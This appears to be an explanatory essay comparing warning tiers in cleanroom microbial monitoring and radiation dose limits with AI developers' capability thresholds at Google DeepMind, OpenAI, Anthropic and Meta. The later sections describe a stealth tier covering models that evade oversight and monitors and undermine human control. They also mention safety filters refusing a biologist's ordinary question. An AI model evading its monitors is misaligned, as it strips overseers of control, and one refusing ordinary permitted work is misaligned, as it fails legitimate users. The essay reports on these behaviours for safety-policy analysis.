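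Comparing the variance with the mean is a quick way to choose between the models. In the 200 plates above, the variance is 0.49 and the mean is 0.5, so the Poisson model is adequate. The plant should repeat the comparison whenever it reviews the alert level. It should also check whether the room has become dirtier, because recalculating from worse data would raise the level.

### Incubation and the batches made in the meantime

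A microbe has to grow into a visible colony before anyone can count it. USP gives a typical incubation time of at least 72 hours, at roughly 20 to 35°C, and longer if the likely contaminants grow slowly. A plant that fills one batch a day and takes a sample on Monday gets the result on Thursday at the earliest. By then it has filled three more batches, and the source of any contamination found in Monday's sample may still be in the room.

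This is why the impact assessment under Annex 1 has to include batches made between the sampling and the report. When a count is abnormally high, USP also recommends reviewing at least the previous two weeks of results for an unusual pattern. With a batch a day on weekdays, one plate could lead investigators to examine the conditions behind about 14 batches.

Taking another sample is less useful in a cleanroom than with a factory control chart, where the operator can do it immediately. USP considers resampling of little value because the people, the work and the air may all have changed in the several days since the contamination, so a clean second plate does not show that the first was wrong.

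Some measurements give an earlier signal. The FDA recommends alarms on the difference in air pressure between rooms, which keeps dirtier air from flowing into cleaner areas. Staff can then restore the pressure before microbes get in. The FDA says a good monitoring system should help staff return a room to its normal condition before it reaches an action level. Rapid microbiological methods, some of which use fluorescence, can also detect microbes in real time. However, Pharmaceutical Technology notes that microbes detected this way may no longer be able to grow, in which case the laboratory can't identify the species.

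The manufacturer can tolerate a delay of several days mainly because it can hold its stock. It uses monitoring results to decide whether to certify a batch, so a late result can still stop contaminated vials from reaching patients. An AI developer could likewise withhold a model until its test results are in, but that would not undo anything the model had already done during training or internal use.

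### What a single count can show

Colony counts take several days of incubation and are still imprecise. USP puts the normal variability of microbiological growth and recovery at a factor of about three in either direction. Commonly used air samplers can differ from each other by a factor of ten. Surface sampling generally recovers less than half of the microbes, even when technicians have put a large number on a test surface. USP concludes that the difference between an alert level of 1 cfu and an action level of 3 cfu is "not analytically significant".

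This criticism applies to the grade B example above, in which only five colonies separate a normal plate from the action limit. The statistical distributions describe how often each count occurs in a stable room, but they can't show how many microbes were there. A plate with no colonies shows only that any contamination was below the detection limit, which nobody knows exactly. Collecting more samples also brings in more microbes, carried by the people who take them. USP's *Microbiological Control and Monitoring of Aseptic Processing Environments*, a later edition of the same chapter, repeats the warning that monitoring can increase contamination and produce false positives.

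USP's alternative is to ignore the number of colonies and record only whether a sample grew anything. The contamination recovery rate is the percentage of samples with any growth, which the plant recalculates every month. USP suggests the following initial rates for air, surfaces, gloves and gowns alike:

| Environment | Suggested recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Isolator or closed barrier system | Below 0.1% |
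| ISO 5 | Below 1% |
| ISO 6 | Below 3% |
| ISO 7 | Below 5% |
| ISO 8 | Below 10% |

An isolator's rate is so low because it is a sealed enclosure that operators reach into through fixed gloves. If a room exceeds its rate, or the rate it has normally achieved, the plant should take corrective action, such as changing the disinfectant, watching how operators work or retraining them in gowning. USP still recommends a thorough investigation when a single ISO 5 sample has more than about 15 cfu, but it accepts that there is no real difference between 14 and 15.

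A recovery rate is a better measure of the state of a room, but only with enough samples. Suppose an ISO 5 area has a true rate of 0.5% and the plant takes 300 samples a month. The measured rate will exceed 1% by chance in about 7% of months. If the true rate rises to 2%, the measured rate has an 85% chance of exceeding 1% in the first full month. With only 50 samples a month, a single contaminated plate puts the measured rate at 2%, so the plant is again reacting to single colonies. Even at a true rate of 0.5%, at least one plate will be contaminated in 22% of months. In an isolator, the measured rate can stay below 0.1% with one contaminated plate only if the plant takes more than 1,000 samples.

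Annex 1 and USP also differ on how to treat an isolated colony. USP considers occasional growth normal in a conventional cleanroom and says it generally needs no specific corrective action, since an investigation will almost certainly fail to find a verifiable cause. Annex 1 requires an investigation after any growth in grade A. If a plant took 60 samples a day in an ISO 5 area and found growth in 0.5% of them, that rate could be acceptable under USP but would trigger an investigation under Annex 1 every three or four days.

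USP is right that one colony is weak evidence that a room has deteriorated. But an open vial may have been a few centimetres from the plate, and the manufacturer still has to decide what to do with that batch, which it can't do from a monthly average. The investigation in Annex 1 is therefore reasonable for grade A, as long as the plant allows its investigators to report that they found no cause. USP warns investigators never to propose a cause without solid scientific evidence.

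### Process simulations and restarting production

Annex 1, in Health Canada's wording, states that each part of the monitoring system has limited reliability on its own and should not serve as an indicator of asepsis. The results are more informative when staff consider them together. The European Commission goes further and says that monitoring or testing alone cannot assure sterility, which depends first on the design of the plant and its procedures.

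Manufacturers therefore also test the whole process. In an aseptic process simulation, or media fill, they run the filling line with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug, incubate the filled containers and look for microbial growth. The simulation includes the interruptions, shift changes and manual interventions that occur in normal production. A new process must pass at least three consecutive simulations. After that, the plant normally repeats the simulation about every six months for each process, filling line and shift.

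A successful simulation is limited evidence too. If 5,000 vials all stay clear, the true contamination rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700, at 95% confidence. Annex 1 sets the target at zero growth, so a single contaminated vial means that the simulation has failed. The manufacturer must then do the following:

- find the most probable root cause and correct it
- review the records of aseptic production since the last successful simulation, and assess the risk to the batches made in that time
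- quarantine everything filled on the line after the failed simulation until it has resolved the failure
- repeat the simulation successfully, normally at least three times in a row.

Production may resume only after successful revalidation. If an operator's actions caused the failure, the plant must also restrict that person's work until they have retrained and requalified. The review can be very large, since a line that fills one batch each working day will have produced about 130 batches if the last success was six months ago.

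These rules are much more demanding than the response to a high plate count, because the failure concerns the whole process. They also define restoring the normal state, the third premise of the argument from precedent. Before restarting production, the manufacturer has to show repeatedly that the line can fill containers without contaminating them, even if the next reading is normal or the manufacturer has found a plausible explanation.

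### Warning letters about ignored limits

Inspectors can compare a plant's written limits with its plates and investigation records, which gives sterile manufacture the outside check that the fourth premise requires. The FDA's published warning letters show some of the ways manufacturers have still failed to respond.

Oakes (2020) reports in *New York ophthalmic drugmaker cited for environmental and data integrity issues* that Altaire Pharmaceuticals, which makes sterile eye products, did not investigate when plates from ISO 5 areas exceeded their action limits. FDA inspectors discovered this in 2019, and the agency also accused the company of serious data integrity breaches. False records would make it harder for inspectors to notice ignored results.

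European Pharmaceutical Review reports that a plate beside an ISO 5 filling area at International Medication Systems, a Californian manufacturer, had too many colonies to count and contained insect larvae. The company said that insects had got into the sealed plates after sampling, which would have let it dismiss the plate as a sampling error. The FDA called this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" and treated the larvae and the heavy growth as evidence about the filling area itself.

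Companies can also choose limits poorly. In the letter *WL Samchundang Pharm Co., Ltd. MAY 13, 2020*, the FDA noted that the South Korean company had set its alert limit for personnel at three colonies per plate and its action limit at four. The one-colony gap is far smaller than the error of the method, so the alert level could hardly give any useful warning. The company also routinely identified only one microbe from each group of similar-looking colonies, so it could easily have missed a change in species. According to ECA Academy's *Microbiological Environmental Monitoring at the Focus of an FDA Warning Letter*, the FDA wanted an independent review of the monitoring data since 2018 and a justification of the limits.

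The agency made a similar demand of UCSF, as BioSpace reports in *UCSF, Par Health hit with FDA warning letters for environmental monitoring issues*. The FDA asked for an independent assessment of how UCSF set its limits and investigated deviations, and an independent review of every sterility test on US products that UCSF had declared invalid in the previous three years.

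## Investigation levels and dose limits in radiation protection

Unlike colony counts, which fall after staff clean a contaminated room, a radiation dose cannot be undone. Hospitals, laboratories and nuclear plants therefore monitor each worker's total dose, which can only rise during the year, and use warning tiers to slow the increase.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out these tiers in *Occupational Radiation Protection* (2018), a safety guide known as GSG-7. The International Labour Office also backs the guide. National regulators can adopt its recommendations but don't have to.

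### Effective dose and the sievert

Radiation harms tissue by depositing energy in it. Physicists measure this energy in grays, and one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue. The same energy does more damage if it comes from alpha particles than from X-rays, and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. The effective dose adjusts for both differences, in three steps:

1. For each organ, multiply the absorbed dose by a weighting factor for the type of radiation. The factor is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, and 20 for alpha particles.
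2. Multiply the result by a weighting factor for the organ, such as 0.12 for the lungs or 0.04 for the thyroid.
3. Add up the results for all the organs.

The total is in sieverts (Sv), or more often in millisieverts (mSv), thousandths of a sievert. If gamma rays deliver 10 milligrays to the lungs and nothing elsewhere, the effective dose is 10 × 1 × 0.12, or 1.2 mSv. The same energy from alpha particles gives 24 mSv. For comparison, natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year.

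Effective dose has to be estimated, because no instrument measures it directly. Workers wear a small badge called a dosimeter, whose reading provides an estimate of the dose from radiation outside the body. If a worker has inhaled or swallowed radioactive material, staff measure how much is in the body or urine and calculate the original intake from that. They express the intake in becquerels (Bq), or radioactive decays per second, and multiply it by a dose coefficient in sieverts per becquerel to estimate the dose.

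For an adult, the dose coefficient includes all the dose the material will deliver over the 50 years after intake. Employers count this whole dose, called the committed dose, in the year of the intake. A worker who inhales a long-lived substance may therefore use up much of that year's limit with radiation the body will receive decades later.

### The tiers in GSG-7

The IAEA's dose limits are fixed numbers, while the figures it gives for recording and investigation levels are only examples.

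| Tier | Value | Who sets it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording level | For example, 1 mSv a year from intakes | Regulator | Staff enter the result in the worker's exposure record |
| Investigation level | For example, 5 mSv a year from intakes | Management, though the regulator may add a general one | Staff look for the cause and review the protective measures |
| Dose constraint | A fraction of the dose limit | Usually the operator or its industry, under the regulator's oversight | Planners normally reject any option that they expect to exceed it |
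| Dose limit | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and 50 mSv in any single year | Law or regulation | Management reports any dose above it to the regulator |

The recording level mainly saves paperwork, because routine monitoring produces many results too small to matter. For radiation from outside the body, the recording level is usually the smallest dose a worker's badge can detect. For intakes of radioactive material, the IAEA recommends that staff keep the measurement even when it is below the recording level, so a series of small results can still reveal a trend.

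Separate limits protect parts of the body that could be directly damaged even when the effective dose is acceptable. The limit for the skin, hands and feet is 500 mSv a year, and the limits for the lens of the eye are the same as those for effective dose. Trainees aged 16 to 18 have a lower effective dose limit of 6 mSv a year.

The dose constraint and the investigation level are easy to confuse, since both lie below the dose limit and neither is a legal maximum. Planners use a constraint to choose how to do a job before it starts, while staff check measured doses against an investigation level. Suppose a nuclear plant has to replace a valve and sets a constraint of 3 mSv per worker for the job. The planners expect each worker to receive 4 mSv without extra shielding and 2 mSv behind a temporary lead screen, so they reject the first option. The crew uses the screen, but one welder's badge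 reads 3.5 mSv. If the investigation level for the job is also 3 mSv, staff must find out why the dose was higher than planned.

The welder's dose does not break any rule. The IAEA advises against using constraints afterwards to check compliance, but accepts them as a benchmark for judging whether the protective strategy was suitable. The plant could use the constraint to assess whether lead screens work as well as its planners assumed, and the investigation level to look into what happened to this welder.

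"Action level" in radiation protection means something different from "action limit" in a clean room. UNSW Embryology's *Radiation terms*, a university glossary, defines an action level as a level for deciding when to intervene in an exposure. If public exposures are consistently above this level, the authorities should consider reducing them, and if workplace exposures are, the employer should set up a radiation protection programme. The usual example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Nobody planned to expose the people in a school built over radon, so their dose could not be controlled beforehand, and the owner uses the action level to decide when to improve the ventilation. In an emergency, too, people can only reduce an exposure that has already begun, for example by sheltering indoors. An action level is therefore not a higher tier that a worker reaches after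 the investigation level.

### Calculating an investigation level

Staff who monitor intakes need to convert an annual dose into an amount of radioactive material per monitoring period. If the employer wants to investigate at a rate of 5 mSv (0.005 Sv) a year and record at a rate of 1 mSv (0.001 Sv), the IAEA's formulas are as follows:

investigation level = 0.005 / (N × e)

recording level = 0.001 / (N × e)

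N is the number of monitoring periods in a year, and e is the dose coefficient. Suppose a laboratory checks its workers every month for a substance with a dose coefficient of 0.00000001 Sv/Bq, a round figure for illustration. Then N × e is 0.00000012, the monthly investigation level is about 41,700 Bq, and the monthly recording level is about 8,300 Bq.

An intake of 41,700 Bq gives a committed dose of 0.42 mSv, so a worker who repeated it every month would reach 5 mSv in a year. Even at five times this rate, the worker would take more than eight months after the first monthly result to reach 20 mSv. The employer has this much time because dose builds up in proportion to the time worked, whereas AI capabilities may grow exponentially.

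A sudden accident leaves no such interval. A single intake of 5 million Bq would give the worker 50 mSv, and the next routine measurement would detect it only afterward. The IAEA therefore puts engineered controls first, such as shielding and containment, followed by working procedures and then protective equipment. Investigation levels help catch gradual deterioration and repeated small mistakes, but preventing accidents depends on workplace design.

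The laboratory must also account for material that leaves the body before the measurement. The IAEA multiplies each level by the fraction of the intake expected to remain, and normally assumes that the intake happened halfway through the monitoring period. With monthly checks, that is about 15 days before the measurement. If half of the material leaves the body every 10 days, about 35% remains after 15 days. Staff would therefore investigate when they found about 14,500 Bq in a worker's body, which the IAEA calls a derived investigation level.

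In this example, the assumption about timing can make the estimate wrong by a factor of nearly three in either direction. If the worker inhaled 41,700 Bq just after the previous check, only about 5,100 Bq would remain a month later, far below the derived level. If the intake happened just before the check, 14,500 Bq would be enough to trigger an investigation, although that is only about a third of the investigation level. Weekly checks would reduce the factor to about 1.3, which is a strong reason to measure more often when a substance leaves the body quickly.

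These formulas start from a fraction of the dose limit, but the IAEA also wants management to consider the workplace's normal doses and how much they vary. Suppose the staff of a hospital pharmacy receive an average of 0.3 mSv a month from external radiation, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mSv. An investigation level of 5 mSv a year would be 0.42 mSv a month. If the doses follow a normal distribution, about one monthly result in eight would exceed this level with nothing wrong. A level of 0.6 mSv a month, three standard deviations above the mean, would cause far fewer false alarms, but a worker who stayed just below it would receive about 7 mSv a year. Management can thus base an investigation level on normal variation, like a control limit or a clean-room alert level, or set it as a fixed share of the legal maximum.

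The investigation level for intakes also has to allow for other sources of exposure. A worker who receives 4.5 mSv a year from intakes and 16 mSv a year from an X-ray machine would never exceed that level, but their total dose would exceed 20 mSv a year.

### What an investigation has to cover

Management should decide in advance who will start an investigation and what each investigation level is for. According to the IAEA, the investigation should address:

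- the circumstances that led to the suspected exposure
- whether the dose measurement is correct
- how likely it is that someone will exceed a dose limit under the present working conditions
- what to correct.

A high reading does not always mean a high dose, so it is important to check the measurement. For example, a nurse may have left a badge in the X-ray room overnight. After an intake of radioactive material, staff can often measure the worker again because some of the material is still in the body. This makes a second measurement more useful here than in a clean room.

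To answer the question about future doses, investigators have to predict whether the exposure will recur. A reading of 6 mSv may come from an unusual repair that the plant will not repeat for ten years, or from a new routine that exposes the same worker every month. The first case might need no correction, while the second could put the worker over 20 mSv within four months. Since the reading is the same in both cases, the response has to depend on the cause.

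### Doses above 20 and 50 mSv

The two-part dose limit allows a worker to receive more than 20 mSv in one year, up to 50 mSv, as long as the five-year total stays within 100 mSv. The IAEA mentions planned maintenance at nuclear power plants and some uranium mining as work that might need this flexibility. It expects doses above 20 mSv to be unusual elsewhere if employers have planned the protection properly.

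When a worker's annual dose is between 20 and 50 mSv, management should review whether the dose was as low as reasonably achievable and correct the protective measures if necessary. It should also consider how to keep the worker's five-year total below 100 mSv, and notify the regulator of the dose and its circumstances. For example, if a maintenance worker receives 35 mSv in the first year, that leaves 65 mSv for the next four years, or an average of about 16 mSv a year.

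Above 50 mSv, the employer has exceeded the single-year limit and must report it to the regulator immediately. It also needs a system for telling the workers concerned. The IAEA considers such cases exceptional, but they do not automatically end a worker's career. The worker may continue with radiation work under two conditions:

- The regulator has considered the worker's health and sees no reason to prevent it.
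- The employer and the regulator have agreed on a temporary dose restriction and how long it will last, after consulting the worker and, where appropriate, a doctor.

A worker who has received 60 mSv in the first year has 40 mSv left for the remaining four years, or 10 mSv a year if spread evenly. The employer can't undo the dose already received, but it can return the worker to a low rate of exposure. The IAEA also wants regulators to protect the right to work of people whose doses are close to a limit. Otherwise, workers would have a reason to leave their badges behind whenever a job was likely to give a high dose.

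### National investigation levels

Regulators have not agreed on a single investigation level. The US Department of Energy's *Investigation Level (IL)* defines the level as any committed dose from an intake that is important enough, for regulatory purposes, to justify further investigation, but gives no figure.

Britain's investigation level is usually given as 15 mSv in a calendar year, or a lower dose if the employer has chosen one. American licensing guidance has commonly offered hospitals a model with two investigational levels, at about 10% and 30% of the dose limit. The hospital's radiation safety officer reviews doses above the lower level and looks for the cause of doses above the upper one. Older recommendations from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the expert body behind most national rules, set the level for recording doses at 10% of the limit and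 the level for investigating them at 30%.

These figures are hard to compare because the limits differ. The American limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). It has no five-year average, so an American worker could legally receive 250 mSv in five years, compared with 100 mSv under the IAEA's limits. A level of 15 mSv is 30% of the American limit but 75% of an annual limit of 20 mSv. At 30%, an employer has plenty of room to find the cause and change the work, but at 75% a single difficult job could use up the remaining dose allowance. A regulator that lowers a limit therefore needs to reconsider every warning tier it has set as a fixed number.

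### Why the tiers are so far below the limit

Regulators assume that extra cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) explains that the ALARA principle (keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable") follows from this linear no-threshold model. At a commonly used estimate of about 5% extra cancer risk per sievert, a dose of 20 mSv adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, and 5 mSv adds 1 in 4,000. The IAEA considers the risk above the dose limit unacceptable, but a worker's risk is only slightly higher at 21 mSv than at 19 mSv.

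Even when doses are below the limit, employers must reduce them as far as is reasonable, given economic and social factors. This resembles the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A £2,000 screen that saves ten people 1 mSv each every year is probably worth buying, but a £200,000 screen that saves them another 0.05 mSv each probably isn't. The IAEA acknowledges that each further reduction tends to cost more, and that when doses are low, even studying the options can cost more than it is worth.

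An investigation level well below the limit helps an employer find doses that it could easily have avoided. If pharmacy staff usually receive 3.6 mSv a year and one of them receives 8 mSv, the extra 4.4 mSv carries some risk under the linear model, even though 8 mSv is well below the limit. A low tier would therefore be useful even if the employer could respond instantly. AI developers can't use this argument directly, because they don't assume that each small increase in ability below a capability threshold does a proportionate amount of harm. For them, a lower tier is useful mainly because it gives them time to respond.

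The linear model is an assumption at low doses. David Brenner, director of Columbia University's Center for Radiological Research, told Texas Public Radio that researchers are looking for a very small increase against a very large background, since about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. If 100,000 workers each received 20 mSv, the linear model would predict about 100 extra cancers on top of the roughly 40,000 that would occur anyway. Chance typically shifts a total of that size by about 150, so even a study this large could easily miss the effect.

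### Whether low tiers become limits in practice

An investigation takes time and may embarrass a manager, so managers have a reason to keep every reading below the level that triggers one. Suppose a repair involves 12 mSv of exposure, however many workers share it, and walking in and out adds 0.5 mSv per person. One worker doing the whole job would receive 12.5 mSv, which is within the limit but above an investigation level of 5 mSv. If the manager divides the job equally among three people, each receives 4.5 mSv and no investigation is required. But their combined dose is 13.5 mSv, so the expected harm is higher under the linear model.

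In the United States, the dispute about unnecessary caution has focused on ALARA, which has no fixed number. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed removing it from its own rules, arguing that the principle is too subjective and leads to overly cautious assessments and inconsistent enforcement. The agency estimates that its full package of changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

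Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies to adopt increasingly strict measures. People also disagree about what is reasonable. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph speed limit that they must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50, 45 or 25.

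Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that removing ALARA would remove companies' incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public. If the only rule were a maximum dose, an employer would have no regulatory reason to prefer 10 mSv to 40 mSv. Nieh's comparison also omits that "reasonably" lets an employer stop when a further reduction costs too much. His complaint about ambiguity is still partly valid, because the employer and the inspector may disagree about how much is too much.

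Investigation levels are less open to this criticism than ALARA. An employer knows the number in advance and must explain a dose that exceeds it, and may conclude that the dose was justified. The NRC's plans suggest that it objects to open-ended duties rather than to tiers. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency considered and rejected a simple "go/no-go" system based entirely on fixed limits. The NRC also found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, and kept the linear model. In place of ALARA, it proposes what it calls a graded approach, in which facilities would have to take more rigorous measures as workers' potential doses approached the limits (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The rule could take effect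 early in 2027.

Graded duties may still encourage managers to plan for doses just below each tier. A regulator can discourage this by accepting investigations that find nothing wrong, so that crossing a tier does not count against the manager. It can also look at the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses from a job. In the repair example, dividing the work raised the collective dose from 12.5 to 13.5 mSv, which a regulator could not see from any individual reading.

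## How AI developers place their warning tiers

Operators can set a lower tier in three ways. They can base it on normal variation, as with control limits and cleanroom alert levels, or set it at a fraction of the limit, as with many radiation investigation levels. They can also base it on how soon the quantity will reach the limit, estimated from how fast it is rising.

### Three tiers from one set of scores

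Suppose an AI developer has a hacking test of 200 tasks and considers a model dangerous if it solves 120. Its current model solves 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across repeated runs. The average has been rising by about 10 tasks a month as new versions come out, and the developer tests new versions every three months.

| Starting point | Calculation | Tier | First quarterly test above the tier |
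|---|---|---|---|
| Normal variation, at three standard deviations | 40 + 3 × 4 | 52 | Month 3, with a score of 70 |
| A fraction of the limit, at 30% | 0.3 × 120 | 36 | Today, with a score of 40 |
| Time to the limit, at one testing interval | 120 − 3 × 10 | 90 | Month 6, with a score of 100 |

At this pace, a model will solve 120 tasks in month 8. The tier at 36 tasks is useless as a warning because the current model has already passed it. A model will cross the tier at 52 in month 3, but that will only show that the new version is better than the old one, which the developer expected. The tier at 90 gives a warning two months before the limit.

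Only the time-based tier depends on the pace of progress. If gains doubled to 20 tasks a month, it would fall to 60, while the others would not move. But its reliability depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to set it. A single release that gained 40 tasks could take the score from 85 to 125 between two tests, and the developer would get no warning.

Even with a correct forecast, a tier set one testing interval below the limit can leave very little time to respond. If a model scores 89, it just misses the tier, and three months later its successor scores 119, only days before the limit. A developer that needs two months to build safeguards has to lower the tier by another 20 tasks, to 70.

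### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest example of a tier placed by time. Version 3.1 came out in April and was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework defines five capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have one each, and AI research has two. Slightly below each critical level is an alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

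Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. The tier of 90 in the example relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. The company partly compensates by running extra tests when it detects a significant jump in ability.

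Outsiders cannot recalculate the size of this buffer, because Google DeepMind publishes no testing interval, assumed rate of progress or score for any alert threshold in version 3.1. In an earlier version, it planned a set of evaluations with a specific alert threshold. The current definition also allows expert assessments and other information. Using more evidence is sensible when a single test can miss a lot, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to apply.

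The cyber threshold has the longest record. Testers give a model hacking challenges suited to an experienced professional to estimate how much it would reduce the cost of a major attack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) drew on a study of more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, in which experts estimated the cost of each phase. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of the test but completed none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had met the alert threshold but not the critical level.

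An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already met the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, a result also recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index of company safety practices. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more cyber ability than its predecessor but still fell between the two tiers. The alert therefore came at least two assessments before any model reached the critical level. The main drawback of such an early alert is that the company has to do extra testing and add safeguards. But if every new model passes the alert threshold, the threshold no longer shows how close the critical level is.

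The CBRN threshold shows that a reading can also fall because the definition has changed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the company could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, though later analysis did. The company then revised its method to focus more on expected real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold. It had scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a laboratory biology benchmark and about the same on a virology troubleshooting benchmark, so the lower reading probably came from the new method rather than a weaker model.

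For AI research, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems with human scores for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one problem, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. The company reports that the average is still below the alert threshold but doesn't say by how much. It may also judge these two critical levels by how much AI is speeding up its own research, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into using AI this way than it does. Most recently, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration.

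When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards, though a plan may instead change the threshold. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must also write a safety case before a general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

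### Tracked Capability Levels as a lower grade of harm

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the critical levels because the harm they cover is "significant but not severe". A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of such harm. The company has defined two so far.

The CBRN tracked and critical levels both concern people with low to medium resources, but the tracked level covers less destructive attacks. Suppose a model could help such a person injure dozens of people with an industrial chemical but gave no useful help with a contagious disease. It might reach the tracked level, and the company would then need safeguards against that danger. But the company would learn little about when a later model could help cause a pandemic, because that requires different knowledge and skills. An alert threshold, by contrast, concerns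 the same harm as the critical level above it.

The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that, without safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The critical levels in the same domain are based instead on how far AI speeds up or automates AI research. A model could become very good at evading its monitors while contributing little to research, so this tier cannot be a reliable early warning of the critical levels either.

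A tracked level also requires the company to assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before a general release. For the stealth level, the company must repeat the assessment periodically and include risky internal uses, such as automating AI research. Alert thresholds apply only to critical levels, but the company also uses its early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to a tracked level.

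In October 2026, the company blurred these distinctions when it described Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's blog review of the safety report, quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that the model, before safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyber and CBRN and the tracked level for stealth. In the 2025 report, the company had used a similar phrase only for models that might already be at a critical level. A model approaching a level sounds more like one that has reached an alert threshold. The two findings lead to different duties, so the company should state which one it means.

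### High and Critical levels at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), places a model at the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and at the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented ones. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice with basic training create a known threat, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

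OpenAI's High and Critical levels determine which controls it needs before it develops or releases a model, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026). A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. High is therefore a separate capability threshold and not mainly a warning of Critical, although its safeguards may give OpenAI a head start on those needed for Critical.

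The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also had low and medium levels. OpenAI removed them in 2025, including a tier that could have warned of High. It kept automated tests whose "indicator" scores trigger further testing by showing that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Like a control chart's warning limit that leads an operator to weigh another four bags, an indicator score prompts a closer look at the present state, but it does not necessarily give notice of a future one.

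In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical during 2026, and the company has published no higher level to warn of greater danger.

### Treating a threshold as crossed by precaution

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a capability threshold without being sure a model has reached it. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can do tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

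Anthropic had done the same two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security measures and restrictions on use. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as it had not determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that requires these measures and restrictions. Its policy at the time required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

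A reader commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asks how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The difference is in the evidence, though the safeguards may be identical. Suppose the model in the hacking example scores 110, and the testers suspect that it would complete 15 more tasks with better tools. The developer could reasonably act as if the model had reached 120, because the measured score may be too low. This precaution deals with uncertainty about the present model, so it differs from an early-warning tier, which deals with the next one.

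Precautionary declarations let a company act without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous, but they give no lead time. The developer needs safeguards on the day it makes the declaration, so it must have started building them earlier, in response to some other signal. If the model is in fact below the threshold, the safeguards also restrict users unnecessarily, for example when a filter against biological weapons refuses an ordinary question from a biologist.

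Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and now relies heavily on published risk reports. It still distinguishes two levels of harm from chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. It introduced protective measures for both, with those for CB-2 as a precaution. Neither the CB-1 level of harm nor the early measures for CB-2 indicate how soon a model will reach CB-2.

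### Meta's reference class

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* classifies models as moderate, high or critical risk. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties, and works out scenarios that could lead to them. Testers then assess whether a model without safeguards could contribute substantially to any of these scenarios.

Meta rates a model high risk if releasing it could make such a contribution. It rates a model critical if continued development alone could do so, or if releasing the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk under its release plans. The two tiers therefore differ partly in when the danger arises and whether safeguards work, not only in how much harm would result. Meta's first version, from 2025, required the company to stop developing a critical model. The new version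 allows development to continue if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

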